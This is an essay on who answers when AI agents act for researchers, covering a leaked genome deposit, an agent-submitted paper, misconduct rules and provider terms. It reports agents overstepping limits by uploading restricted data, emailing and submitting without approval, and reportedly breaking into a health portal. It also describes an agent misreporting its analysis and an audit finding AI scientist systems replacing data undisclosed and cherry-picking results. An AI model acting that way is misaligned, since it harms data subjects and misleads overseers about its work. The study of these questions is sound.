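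Prompting the scholar for approval is therefore not always enough. It works for an email to a colleague, because she is entitled to decide whether to send it. With the dbGaP files, she needed a warning that neither she nor anyone else at the university could approve the upload.

### Who must be told, and by when

At nine on Monday, Ruiz's first job is to take the files offline. Her second is to call the office that signed the agreement, because the university is also in breach and has its own duties.

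Under NIH's agreement, they must notify the committee that granted access within 24 hours of identifying an unauthorised release, so the notice is due by nine on Tuesday. A detailed written report must follow within three business days of that notice. COGR, an association of American research universities, describes the same two deadlines for developers who build tools with NIH data. Users must also tell NIH within 24 hours if they learn that the research itself has significant potential to harm participants, their families or the groups they belong to.

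If Ruiz worked in Dublin, European law could apply too. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the organisation in charge of personal data to report a breach to the data-protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. A breach is exempt only if it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The 72 hours would run out at nine on Thursday. The university could send what it knew by then and supply the rest later. If it missed the deadline, it would have to explain why.

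It might object that the files contain no names and so are not personal data. That argument is weak when whole genomes are on an open website, because anyone who has DNA from a participant or a close relative may be able to find a match. The GDPR also puts genetic data in a special category with extra protection. Ireland's Data Protection Commission described significant risks in connecting agents to services that hold special-category data, such as health records, in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, though it was mainly concerned about the use of the data to train models.

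The 72 hours probably did not begin on Friday evening, when the agent's log recorded the upload. Regulators generally count from when the organisation is reasonably certain that a breach has happened, and a log that nobody has read does not make anyone certain. But they also expect organisations to be able to detect breaches promptly, so a university that let an agent run unmonitored all weekend might meet the 72-hour deadline and still have to explain why nobody was checking.

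If the risk to the participants is high, the GDPR requires the organisation to tell them as well. Ruiz cannot do so because she does not know who they are. Unlike in OpenAI's case, though, the institutions that collected the samples may still have the list that links codes to names. If they do, NIH can ask them to write to the participants.

The notice also has to reach someone who will act on it. Seetharaman and colleagues report that, according to the Australian prime minister, OpenAI discovered in August that its agents had broken into a government health data portal, and told the government on 10 September by writing to a general inbox. The prime minister told OpenAI's chief executive that this was unacceptable. Under NIH's agreement, Ruiz's university knows which committee to write to.

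### What can be withdrawn and what persists

A public repository can usually take the files down within a day or so of a request. The page often stays up, with a note that the depositor has withdrawn the data, because other works may already cite its permanent link. Keeping the page does no harm if its description contains nothing sensitive.

The main problem is the 31 downloads. An archive can deal with downloads much better when it knows who its users are, as an incident at NIH's own archive, dbGaP, shows. In a table of data incidents, NIH (2018) describes a dataset that had to be removed because of a problem with an investigator's submission, after 64 approved users had downloaded it. NIH asked those users to destroy their copies and all analyses based on them, and confirmed that they had. The investigator reported the incident to the ethics board, and NIH later posted a corrected version.

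NIH could do this because each of the 64 had applied for access and signed an agreement. An open repository may record only the number of downloads. Some of the 31 downloads may have been made by automated programs that copy whatever appears on the site, and others by researchers in any country who have made no such agreement. Most of the researchers would probably delete the files if Ruiz could ask them.

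Copies of restricted data can remain even after a well-run deletion. The University of Washington's *Approved User Assurance NIH Controlled Access Data* (2025) requires researchers to delete a project's data from storage, machines and databases when they finish. It allows copies on shared backups to remain until the university routinely discards the backups, provided that nobody restores them without a new approval from NIH. If Tom's agent ran on a provider's servers, copies may also remain there until the provider deletes them on its own schedule.

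The participants cannot change their genomes, and their children share half of the DNA recorded in the files. This makes the upload harder to undo than almost anything else an agent could do for Ruiz.

### Why a grant application is safer

Suppose Tom had instead asked the agent to get a grant application ready for NIH, and it had been just as quick to act. It could have written the research plan, filled in the budget and uploaded the attachments, but it could not have submitted the application from Ruiz's account.

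A user's role in eRA Commons determines what she can do there, as UTHealth Houston explains, and it is the signing official who approves submissions. The agent's work would have waited for someone in the grants office to look at it. If that person had approved it too quickly, the university could still have withdrawn the application before review, though with some embarrassment.

Here the software enforces the division of authority that the university has written down. A public repository cannot easily do this, because it lacks information about what a file contains and who has rights over it, and anyone with an account can publish there. The NIH arrangement would also fail if a signing official connected an agent to her own account and let it approve submissions. This is another reason for the agency's special warning to signing officials about their passphrases.

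The official's approval also has limits. NIH (2025) found evidence that AI tools had enabled some principal investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. Each application needed approval from someone authorised to sign for a university. A grants office mainly checks the budget, eligibility and the commitments the university would take on, and it would be unreasonable to expect it to judge 40 research plans.

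NIH responded by limiting each investigator to six applications a year. According to Emory University's *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*, it also decided not to treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicants' original ideas. The signatures had ensured that the universities backed the applications, but not that anyone had thought hard about them.

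### Responsibility on paper

The signing official in Ruiz's case signed the data agreement two years before the upload. She has never met Tom and could not have known that his agent was filling in a web form on a Friday evening, while Ruiz was at dinner. Yet Ruiz and the university are responsible for the breach under the agreement, to which the company that built the agent is not a party. One could fairly object that such rules assign formal responsibility to people who could not have prevented the act, and do not make the next dataset any safer.

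OpenAI's experience gives this complaint some weight. The company has its agents' internal logs and many engineers, yet Seetharaman and colleagues report that in several episodes it did not notice for months what its agents had done. A university grants office with a dozen staff will not do better by reading activity records.

The main reply is that the rules establish in advance whose permission is needed. Before the upload, Tom could have found out that sharing the files required NIH's written approval and that he had to go through his university's signing official. Because of the agreement, everybody at Monday's meeting knows that the deposit was unauthorised, whom to notify and how many hours are left, so they don't have to begin by arguing about whether the journal's policy was a good enough reason to publish. That benefits the study participants even if nobody at the meeting deserves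 much blame.

Ruiz and the university were helpless only on Friday evening. In the two years before, they could have decided whether agents were allowed to run on machines that held controlled-access data, and whether those machines could upload to the open web. Such precautions can go as far as banning downloads. If an institution does not meet the ABCD Study's required security standard and has no plan to fix the problem, its researchers must analyse the data inside the study's own secure system. An agent working under that arrangement would have found no files in Tom's folder.

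The reply is weaker when whoever acts does not know there is anything to ask. The agent had the journal's guidelines and what appeared, from the folder, to be an ordinary dataset. The agreement was in a filing system at the grants office. Ruiz could have taken five minutes to put a short note beside the data, saying that nobody may share them and naming a contact, which would have given the agent a reason to stop.

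Most of the blame belongs to Tom, who knew the data were restricted and gave an agent both the files and the means to publish them. Ruiz deserves some blame for the shared password, and because leading the project carries a duty to supervise. The signing official deserves little, unless she let the university vouch for the security of its systems without asking whether agents were running on them.

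## An agent that submits a paper, and what a principal investigator answers for

Professor Ruiz and her university had to answer for the genomes on the open web because they had made an agreement with NIH. Most papers involve no such agreement. If an agent submits a paper in Ruiz's name, she has to answer for it because the paper lists her as an author and because she runs the laboratory.

### The first AI-written submissions

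In early 2025 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, submitted three papers written by its system, The AI Scientist-v2, to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. Sakana had asked the conference's leaders and the workshop's organisers for permission. The reviewers knew that a few of the 43 submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones. One of the three papers was accepted, and Sakana withdrew it before publication, as it had planned from the start to do with any accepted paper.

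Two start-ups, Intology and Autoscience, also got AI-written papers into ICLR workshops that year, but without asking permission. Some academics accused them of using volunteer reviewers as unpaid product testers.

The start-ups may have checked their papers more thoroughly than Sakana did. *The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) describes the start-ups' products as systems whose work human experts must verify before the experiments, before the writing and at the end. Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 can go from an idea to a finished paper without human help. Checking their papers still did not entitle the start-ups to the reviewers' time. Sakana had permission, but that did not make its papers any sounder.

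Later in 2025, a paper by Intology's system got into the main conference of the ACL, a leading meeting in computational linguistics. By 2026, AI-written papers were no longer remarkable in themselves, and the people who run archives worried more about how many there were.

### Limits and bans at arXiv

Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers on the server arXiv before peer review. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Since October, a researcher can submit only two papers per calendar month and have at most three active at once. arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it and the research meets arXiv's standards. Volunteers moderate the submissions, and Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a fairly small share of authors was taking up a disproportionate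 part of the moderators' time with poor papers.

arXiv had already announced penalties in May. An author who submits unchecked AI output faces a one-year ban, according to Research Information, and afterwards must get each paper accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting it. The threshold is high. CERN Courier (2026) quotes arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, as requiring "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". References to papers that do not exist would count, as would a leftover remark in which the model offers to revise its summary. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that experts on research integrity liked the policy but doubted that anyone could police it at scale.

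Both measures apply to people, whatever software they use. If an agent posts two thin papers from Ruiz's account on 1 December, she has to wait until January to post a good one. The ban may also apply to co-authors who never used the agent. In the announcement, which FlowingData (2026) reproduces, Dietterich wrote that everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for all of it, however they produced the contents.

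### A paper that nobody approved

Suppose Ruiz's laboratory has recorded 3,000 nights of sleep from its own volunteers, who wore wrist sensors. On Thursday Tom gives an agent the recordings and a half-written draft and tells it to finish the paper. The analysis runs slowly on the full dataset, so the agent uses only 1,200 nights but writes that the study analysed 3,000. It then lists Ruiz, Tom and Ana, a statistician in Lisbon, as authors and submits the paper to arXiv from Ruiz's account before any of the three has read it.

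The most widely used rules on authorship come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which has more than 4,500 member journals according to *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research*. *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (Levy, 2024) lists the ICMJE's four conditions, all of which an author must meet: contributing substantially to the conception or design of the work, drafting or reviewing its content, approving the final version, and agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of it.

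By this standard, none of the three people named on the sleep paper is an author, because nobody approved the final version. The agent cannot be an author either, because the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, bars AI tools from authorship on the grounds that they cannot take responsibility for a paper. Resnik and colleagues add that only someone who can make an informed choice based on their own values can consent to publication.

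In *AI and Responsible Authorship*, Pennock treats authorship as less about writing the text than about authorising the paper as a fair account of the evidence. If he is right, letting an agent draft a paper is a much smaller step than letting it submit one. Scholars have long had help with their prose from colleagues and paid editors, but when they submit a paper, they vouch for it to readers.

Ruiz can truthfully say that she never approved the paper. She still has to withdraw it because it went out from her account, and arXiv will keep the earlier version public even after she does. If she reads the paper on Monday and leaves it up, she can no longer say that she didn't approve it.

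### What counts as research misconduct

Funders hold the person who leads the project responsible. NIH's grants policy makes the principal investigator accountable to her university for the proper conduct of the work, including the reports that NIH requires. The federal regulation on research misconduct, 42 CFR Part 93, covers research supported by NIH and the other US Public Health Service agencies, as well as applications for that support. It gives universities and their members an "affirmative duty" to ensure the integrity of all such work, according to the text on eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

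A scholar can fall short of that duty without committing misconduct. To find misconduct, the university or the government must show that she fabricated, falsified or plagiarised something, that this departed significantly from accepted practice in her field, and that she acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The evidence must make all of this more likely than not. Honest error and differences of opinion do not count as misconduct.

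The regulation did not define the three states of mind until its revision in 2024. A person now acts intentionally if she aims to carry out the act, and knowingly if she is aware of it. She acts recklessly if she goes ahead "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". The Office of Research Integrity's non-binding *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026) explains that a researcher is reckless only if she knew of the risk "under the particular circumstances" and did not care. It is not enough that she departed from good practice or should have taken more care.

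The false sentence about 3,000 nights could count as falsification, because the definition covers leaving out data so that the record misrepresents the research. Neither Tom nor Ruiz intended this or knew of it, so if either committed misconduct, it was through recklessness.

### Judging a laboratory head for other people's work

In 2023 a panel of scientists reported to Stanford's trustees on twelve papers by Marc Tessier-Lavigne, a neuroscientist who was then the university's president. The panel found signs that other people had manipulated data in several papers from laboratories he ran. It found no evidence that he had manipulated data himself or known about it when the papers came out, and it did not consider him reckless for missing it.

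The panel was more critical of what he did later. Several times over two decades, colleagues or outsiders had raised concerns about particular papers, and he had not decisively corrected the record. The panel also noted how often such problems had occurred in his laboratories, at more than one institution. Some former laboratory members described a culture that favoured people who got the results he hoped for. He resigned as president, remained a professor and said he would retract three papers.

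The panel assessed misconduct, supervision and the handling of errors separately. To decide whether he had committed misconduct, it asked what he knew when each paper appeared. It judged his supervision by how he ran the laboratory, and his handling of the errors by what he did once somebody pointed them out. A head of laboratory can be innocent of misconduct and still supervise badly and handle errors poorly.

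A principal investigator who knows what is in a document is not excused by being head of the laboratory. In a recommended decision from 2018, an administrative law judge at HHS, the US health department, found that a principal investigator had intentionally committed misconduct "by submitting" a grant application that contained plagiarised text. According to the Office of Research Integrity's charge, the copied text made up 40% of the section on aims and half of the section on methods. The judge recommended barring the investigator from federal funding for two years. The misconduct he found was the act of submitting. When an agent submits a paper overnight, it is less clear that any person has performed that act, so a committee would have to look at what the people around the agent knew and allowed.

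### From supervising a student to supervising an agent

Resnik and colleagues advise scientists to treat an agent like a graduate student or a postdoc, which means expecting mistakes and giving critical feedback. Much of a supervisor's ordinary work carries over to agents. She chooses the task, says what is off limits, asks to see the data behind a figure and becomes suspicious when everything works the first time.

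Trust carries over less well to an agent. The head of a laboratory can't watch everything a postdoc does, so she relies on his honesty. That is usually reasonable, because he understands what honesty requires and could lose his career by faking a result. An agent has no career to lose, and its good record is weaker evidence than a person's because the provider may have changed the model since. Resnik and colleagues point out that it can be hard to say when an updated agent is still the same system. They suggest giving each agent an identifier, like researchers' ORCID numbers, so that users can trace a particular kind of error to a particular system.

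On the other hand, a supervisor can see far more of an agent's work. A postdoc's notebook contains what he chose to write down, while an agent can leave a record of every file it opened and every analysis it abandoned. "I could not have known" is a fair excuse for a professor whose postdoc altered an image at home, but a poor one if a log on the laboratory's server recorded in plain English that the agent dropped 1,800 nights to save time.

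Ruiz, though, did not start this agent. She supervises Tom, who supervises the agent. Her main duties are to know whether people in her laboratory use agents, to tell them what they must check, and to keep her arXiv password to herself. If she has done that and Tom ignores her, she is in much the same position as any professor whose postdoc breaks a rule.

### An audit of two AI scientists

Luo and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested how far a supervisor could rely on reading the finished paper. They examined Agent Laboratory and Sakana's AI Scientist-v2, two open-source systems that can carry out a machine-learning project from idea to write-up. They invented a problem to make sure that it was not in either system's training data. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule accepts or rejects it. A rule might accept only rows with exactly three triangles and a red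 shape in fourth place. The systems had to develop a program that learns the rule, test it and write a paper.

The run-by-run results are in Luo and colleagues' 2025 preprint. In the first experiment, each system had to pick four of 20 datasets to test its program on. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, regardless of how the researchers had ordered them. The AI Scientist-v2 spread its choices evenly until it could see the best previous score on each dataset. The share of easy datasets among its choices then rose from 18% to 47%.

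In the second experiment, the researchers randomly mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test items, so a program that didn't use the test labels could score no more than about 80% or 70%. A higher score would suggest that a system had used them. Neither system did, but The AI Scientist-v2 reported a perfect score in three of its 20 runs after replacing the data with a smaller set or one it had made up. It replaced the data in five runs altogether. Agent Laboratory did so in two of its 20 runs, and neither of the two resulting papers mentioned it.

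A third experiment tested whether the systems chose measures of success because they made the results look better. It found no sign of this, though Agent Laboratory's choice depended heavily on which measure the instructions listed first.

The fourth concerned which results the systems report. Both run several experiments and use an automatic scorer to choose the best. The researchers gave the scorer five candidates, then reversed the candidates' final test results, so that the one with the worst results in development had the best test score. After the change, The AI Scientist-v2 chose that candidate 49% of the time, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory chose it 10% of the time, up from 1%. In human research this is a form of p-hacking, trying many analyses and reporting the one that came out well. A laboratory that rewards only the postdocs with exciting results encourages the same thing.

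Finally, the researchers asked an AI auditor to sort faulty projects from sound ones, with equal numbers of each. In the version they published in October 2026, the auditor was right 53.7% of the time when it had only the paper, hardly better than chance, and 81.5% of the time when it also had the logs and the code.

These numbers have limits, because the auditor had instructions on which faults to look for, the researchers had planted some of the faults themselves, and they tested only two systems. One of these, The AI Scientist-v2, wrote its code with o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, and a newer agent may well behave better. But the result about reading the paper alone probably depends less on the model, because a paper that falsely reports 3,000 nights reads just like one that truthfully does. Even if Ruiz had read the manuscript line by line before it went out, she would have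 had little chance of noticing the false claim.

### When an unchecked paper becomes reckless

Shah presented the findings at the World Conferences on Research Integrity in May 2026 (Library Learning Space, 2026). A scholar who has heard of them and still lets an agent submit unread work seems to be ignoring a known risk.

In *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, Resnik and Hosseini (2026) take roughly this view of AI tools in general. They think that, because the tools are known to invent facts and plagiarise, a researcher who does not check the output shows indifference to the risk. They also report that only a few findings of misconduct have rested on recklessness alone.

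The Office of Research Integrity published its guidance two months later, and it makes their argument harder to use. That a risk is well known does not prove that this researcher knew of it. Consider three versions of Tom:

- He has never heard of the audit and thinks of the agent as a fast and reliable assistant. He was careless, but the guidance says that carelessness is not enough.
- He went to Shah's talk, but he uses a commercial agent that came out a year after the systems in the audit. He can say he believed that newer products no longer do this. A committee might doubt him, but it would need evidence about what he thought of this agent and this task.
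- He caught the same agent dropping data in October. In November he lets it finish and submit a paper without looking at the analysis. He knew of the risk in these very circumstances and did nothing about it, which is recklessness on almost any reading.

So the audit alone will seldom turn an error into misconduct, though it makes the second Tom's excuse less convincing every month. Committees will not have to rely on his word either, because his instructions to the agent would be evidence of his state of mind, like the emails, hard drives and successive versions of a manuscript that the guidance mentions. Deleting the agent's log after learning of an allegation would make things worse. If the log counts as a research record, as it probably does when it documents an analysis, the regulation treats deliberately destroying it as evidence of misconduct.

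This rule, like Quinn's excuse for Velvet Vale, favours people who avoid finding out. Universities can counter this by requiring everyone to read one page about undisclosed changes to data, and confirm that they have read it, before connecting an agent to research data. Few people could then claim that they didn't know about the risk.

If Ruiz had instead read the manuscript carefully and missed the problem, the exception for honest error should protect her, at least the first time. The audit shows that such a reading is a weak check, but spending an evening on the draft would show that she was not indifferent to whether it was true.

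arXiv's ban and the misconduct rule also catch different faults. arXiv does not ask what an author knew, but it acts only on evidence that anyone can see. An invented reference could get Ruiz banned for a year, while the missing 1,800 nights would pass unnoticed. Under the federal rule it is nearly the other way round. Resnik and Hosseini think an invented reference is fabrication only where the references serve as data. In their example, a review finds that five of 100 articles mention a drug's side effect, and none of the five exists. In an ordinary paper an invented reference is poor scholarship, whereas misreporting how much data the authors analysed goes to the heart of the definition.

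### Oversight, and what it costs

Resnik and colleagues say that scientists who use agents have a duty to oversee them carefully, disclose what the agents did, and be accountable for the research after publication.

They describe oversight as having a person at every stage of a project, from the hypothesis to the final draft. *AI and authorship*, a 2026 statement of norms, lists what authors should verify in AI-assisted work, including citations, data, code, statistical claims and conclusions. One objection is that people use agents to save labour, and checking the work properly may take as long as doing it.

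The system that Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues describe in *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) designed three psychology studies, collected data online from 288 people and wrote the papers. Each project took about 17 hours of computing and cost about $114, on top of roughly $4,500 for the participants. If a scientist whose time costs $50 an hour spent three working days checking one of these papers, the check would cost $1,200, about ten times as much as the agent.

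A three-day check still saves the scientist a lot of time, because the study would otherwise have taken weeks or months. It sounds absurd only when compared with the agent's bill. Many checks are also much quicker than the work they test. In five minutes, Tom could have compared the number of nights in the analysis with the number in the paper.

The objection holds for some work. Ana might have to rebuild a complicated statistical model to be sure of it, and somebody has to go through a very long log to find out whether an agent tried twenty analyses and kept one. Another AI system can help with the log, though the auditor at Carnegie Mellon misjudged almost one project in five. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* mentions a proposal that institutions employ specialists to validate AI output, which might suit a laboratory where nobody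 can read code.

Resnik and colleagues reply that efficiency should not come at the expense of rigour and accountability. They could have added that a scholar who does not have time to check a paper can leave it unsubmitted. If she submits it anyway, arXiv's volunteers, the reviewers and eventually the readers have to check it for her, and they know less about the data than she does.

The hours she spends checking the work also give her a much better claim to authorship than someone who typed a prompt and skimmed the result. Resnik and colleagues consider the objection that when an agent does nearly all the work, no human has contributed enough to be an author. They answer that people should contribute more, preferably from the start, but they accept that auditing the data or reproducing the experiment can add to a project's value.

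### What disclosure can and cannot do

Since 2023, ICMJE has told journals to require authors to disclose their use of AI when they submit a paper. Resnik and colleagues want authors to name the agent and its version, and to say precisely what it did in the research, such as whether it designed the experiments or ran them.

Readers of the sleep paper would know from such a statement to be careful, but they would not learn about the missing nights, because Tom did not know about them. Luo and colleagues therefore ask journals to require the complete logs and code of research that agents carry out on their own. Other people could then find what the authors missed, and the difference between 53.7% and 81.5% is a good argument for the requirement.

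They admit that storage and proprietary systems could be obstacles. In medicine, privacy is a bigger obstacle. An agent that has processed 3,000 nights of recordings may have copied names, dates or diagnoses into its log, and publishing that log could cause a breach as bad as the one with the genomes. A journal could let an auditor inspect such logs in confidence, or accept a version without the personal details.

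### Accountability and Levy's challenge

The third duty begins after publication, when authors have to answer questions about the paper, share data and methods, correct the record and respond to allegations. Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem harsh to hold a scientist morally responsible, and possibly legally liable, for data that her agent fabricated, since principal investigators do not usually take full responsibility for their staff's misdeeds.

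Someone who escapes the harshest blame can still have to explain and repair what went wrong. Tessier-Lavigne had to correct his papers even though the panel cleared him of misconduct. Similarly, Ruiz can owe arXiv a withdrawal and Ana an apology without being guilty of falsification. Resnik and colleagues describe a misconduct charge over an agent's act as unprecedented, and ask for guidance on where negligence ends and recklessness begins.

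Levy argues that COPE's reason for excluding AI tools from authorship applies to many human authors too. In a large medical study, one person knows the statistics, another knows the patients at one hospital, and often nobody can vouch for the whole study. He sees three options for journals. They could drop responsibility as a condition of authorship, in which case some AI systems may already qualify. They could enforce ICMJE's conditions strictly and deny authorship to a great many humans. Or they could ask each author to answer only for her own contribution, which would still exclude AI systems because they cannot answer even for theirs.

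His description of modern science is hard to dispute, and the third option fits it best. If each author answers for her own part, nobody answers for the agent's part until one of the authors takes it on. In the sleep paper that should be Tom, who gave the agent the data and could have looked at the analysis. The authors could say so in the paper, since many journals already ask them to say who did what.

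Levy also considers a milder reading of ICMJE's fourth condition, under which an author need only make sure that somebody investigates and resolves any questions about the work. He rejects it as too undemanding, because a research coordinator who had no part in the study could do that. It is too weak a test of who deserves credit, but readers who find an error mostly want somebody to investigate and correct it. The head of a laboratory can promise them that without understanding every line of the code.

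His argument also does not excuse the submission itself. Ruiz may be unable to follow Ana's statistics, and Ana may know nothing about wrist sensors, but each knows whether she has agreed to publish. Tom could have asked them both in one email before he gave the agent access to the account. Ana had never seen the paper, so she does not owe its readers an explanation of it, though she would be wise to write to arXiv herself and ask it to remove her name.

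## Where the three models agree and where they part

Ana led nothing, authorised nothing and held no account, so she does not have to answer for the sleep paper under any of the three models of responsibility. Whether Ruiz, Tom or the university has to answer for it depends on the model and on which of the four questions about responsibility one asks.

### The four cases compared

In the table, "email" is a simple invented case in which an agent writes to a professor's colleagues from her account, although she did not ask for that message. "Deposit" is the upload of the narcolepsy genomes, and "submission" is the sleep paper. Courts developed the law of agency for people and companies, so applying it to software is an analogy.

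| Case and model | Whose act? | Who must explain? | Who is sanctioned or pays? | Who repairs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email: agency | The professor's, if she authorised it, seemed to, or later accepted it | The professor | The professor, for any promise that binds her | The professor |
| Email: PI | The professor's, if it concerned her project | The professor | Normally nobody | The professor |
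| Email: delegation | The professor's, if it was hers to send | The professor | Nobody, unless it used a power she lacked | The professor, or the office that holds the power |
| Velvet Vale: agency | Quinn's, if he left it free to choose whom to write to | Quinn | Quinn, if anyone had suffered a loss | Quinn |
| Velvet Vale: PI | Quinn's, by analogy, because he ran the agent | Quinn | Nobody, as he has no university or funder | Quinn |
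| Velvet Vale: delegation | Unauthorised, because the moderators had refused | Quinn | The agent's account, which the moderators closed | The moderators and Quinn |
| Deposit: agency | Tom's, and perhaps Ruiz's because she lent him the account | Tom and Ruiz | The university, as their employer | Ruiz |
| Deposit: PI | Ruiz's, as head of the project | Ruiz, with Tom's help | Mainly Tom, and Ruiz for poor supervision | Ruiz |
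| Deposit: delegation | Unauthorised, because only NIH could allow it | Ruiz and the university | Ruiz and the university | Ruiz and the university |
| Submission: agency | Ruiz's as far as arXiv can tell, but not Ana's | Tom and Ruiz | The university, if anyone suffered a loss | Ruiz |
| Submission: PI | Ruiz's, as head of the project | Ruiz, with Tom's help | Anyone who was reckless | Ruiz |
| Submission: delegation | Unauthorised, because no author had agreed to publish | Tom and Ruiz | Ruiz, if arXiv restricts her account | Ruiz |

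The three models agree most on who should repair the damage, partly because only the account holder can easily withdraw a paper or take down a file, and people who receive a strange email reply to the address it came from. The models also largely agree on who must explain what happened. They differ most on whose act it was and who pays, because each protects a different party.

The law of agency mainly protects outsiders. They cannot see what a principal told her agent in private, so they may rely on what she led them to believe. The same law makes employers pay for most harm their staff carelessly cause at work, which is why the university could be liable for harm caused by the data deposit.

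The PI model protects the research record. Readers of a false paper need someone to correct it, whether or not the head of the laboratory ordered the mistake. Delegation rules protect the institution, and the people it has made promises to, from commitments made by someone without the authority to make them.

### Four situations that divide the models

Sometimes an agent does something that its access allows but nobody asked for. Suppose a company offers Ruiz fifty free wrist sensors if it can see her results before publication. Her agent, which she set up to sort her mail, replies that she accepts.

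Under the law of agency, Ruiz gave the agent no authority to accept. The company could hold her to the reply only if she had given it good reason to think the agent could accept, and a firm that deals with universities probably knows that professors rarely sign such agreements. If she keeps and uses the sensors, though, she may have ratified the deal, which means that she accepted it afterwards and it binds her as if she had authorised it. Under the PI model, she must deal with the reply whoever wrote it, because a sponsor with an early look at the results could influence the research. Under the delegation rules, the university is not bound, and using the sensors doesn't change that, because only someone who could have signed the agreement can ratify it. An email to the company the same day, with a copy to the grants office, would satisfy all three models.

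An agent may go wrong even when the scholar is careful. Suppose Ruiz requires approval for every message and tests the setting for a month, but a software fault makes the product send an email anyway. Under the PI model, her care is a good defence against any charge of misconduct or poor supervision. Under the law of agency, it matters less if a recipient reasonably relied on the email. Her care has no bearing on whether she had the power to do what the email did. Under all three models, she still has to write to the recipient.

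The models disagree in a different way when an agent's action is useful. For example, a funder wants a report by midnight, and only the university's signing official may submit it. She asks an agent to fill in the form in her browser, then goes home ill. At 11:50 p.m. the agent submits the report, which is accurate, and saves the laboratory's next payment.

Ruiz has nothing to correct, and under the law of agency the university can ratify the submission. Under the delegation rules, something did go wrong, because the official's name is on a statement she never made. She should read the report in the morning, confirm it, tell the funder what happened and stop the agent from submitting forms. If the university just accepted the benefit each time, its rule would soon apply only to reports with mistakes.

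The hardest situation involves Lena, a doctoral student who has no agent of her own. Ruiz gives her the password to a personal ChatGPT account connected to Ruiz's mailbox, which Ruiz once set to send email without asking. Lena asks the agent for eight people who could review the laboratory's next paper, because the journal's form has a box for suggestions. The agent finds eight, writes to them as Ruiz to ask if they are willing, and attaches the manuscript, which contains an unpublished method of Ana's. The journal, which forbids authors to approach reviewers, rejects the paper.

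Under the law of agency, the eight recipients can treat the email as Ruiz's because they have never heard of Lena. Under the PI model, Lena is a trainee and Ruiz is responsible for supervising her. Under the delegation rules, Ruiz had no right to lend the account, and nobody in the laboratory could invite reviewers because that is the editor's job. None of the three models includes the company whose product sent eight emails when it was asked for a list.

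### What providers leave to the user

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid Ruiz to share her password or let anyone else use her account, and make her responsible for everything that happens under it. Lena's request therefore counts as Ruiz's own in her dealings with OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for what Dots and other agentic features do and share on their behalf. Users must also provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences, including "reviewing actions and communications". Anthropic likewise makes users responsible for "all Actions" and requires them to promise that they have the necessary permissions. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic also warns that actions may not "operate as you intended". Users are therefore responsible even when an action does not work as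 they intended.

OpenAI limits its liability to $100 or what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is more, which comes to $240 for a year's subscription at $20 a month. It excludes indirect losses, and disputes go to arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account. An organisation that uses the service on these terms must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sues over that use, as far as the law permits.

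If a university buys ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI will cover claims that the product's output infringes someone's intellectual property, unless, for example, the university ignored a relevant safety feature. That might help if an agent copied a page of somebody's book into a paper, but it would not help with leaked genomes or eight unwanted emails.

There is a fair case for holding the user responsible for much of this. OpenAI does not know which of Ruiz's files are under contract or what her journal forbids, and no provider would insure a university against a genomic data breach as part of a $20 subscription. But users cannot inspect or retrain the model, and they see only their own agent's mistakes, while the provider can learn from the mistakes of every user's agent.

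Experts on AI risk assign more responsibility to developers than the terms do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in several rounds. They gave developers of general-purpose AI the highest responsibility for reducing most risks, and users "moderate" responsibility at most. The experts were considering AI risks in general rather than specific errors such as misdirected emails, but one expert's reason also applies here, which is that developers decide how a system works, including its default settings.

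Defaults matter because many people never change them. The provider bears more of the responsibility if its product sends things without asking by default, and the user bears more if she turns off approval requests after a clear warning. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before Dots act. When a check of that kind misses an obviously unwanted email, it is hard to blame the user. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls the agents "an extension of you", which fits the terms well, but OpenAI also advertises that they can work on their own, and the comparison gets weaker the more they do so.

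Terms of service bind only the people who accept them. The eight reviewers and the 4,000 people whose genomes Tom's agent published accepted no terms, so they can still bring any claims the law allows against OpenAI. The terms also do not settle how Ruiz and Lena should divide the blame.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

European law will soon give some of those outsiders a stronger claim. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer, and that no contract clause can remove its liability to the victim.

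The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property for personal use, and the loss or corruption of data that people do not use professionally. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that victims no longer have to bear the first 500 euros of property damage. Financial loss alone is not enough for a claim. ActuIA cites JPMorgan Chase's warning in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses.

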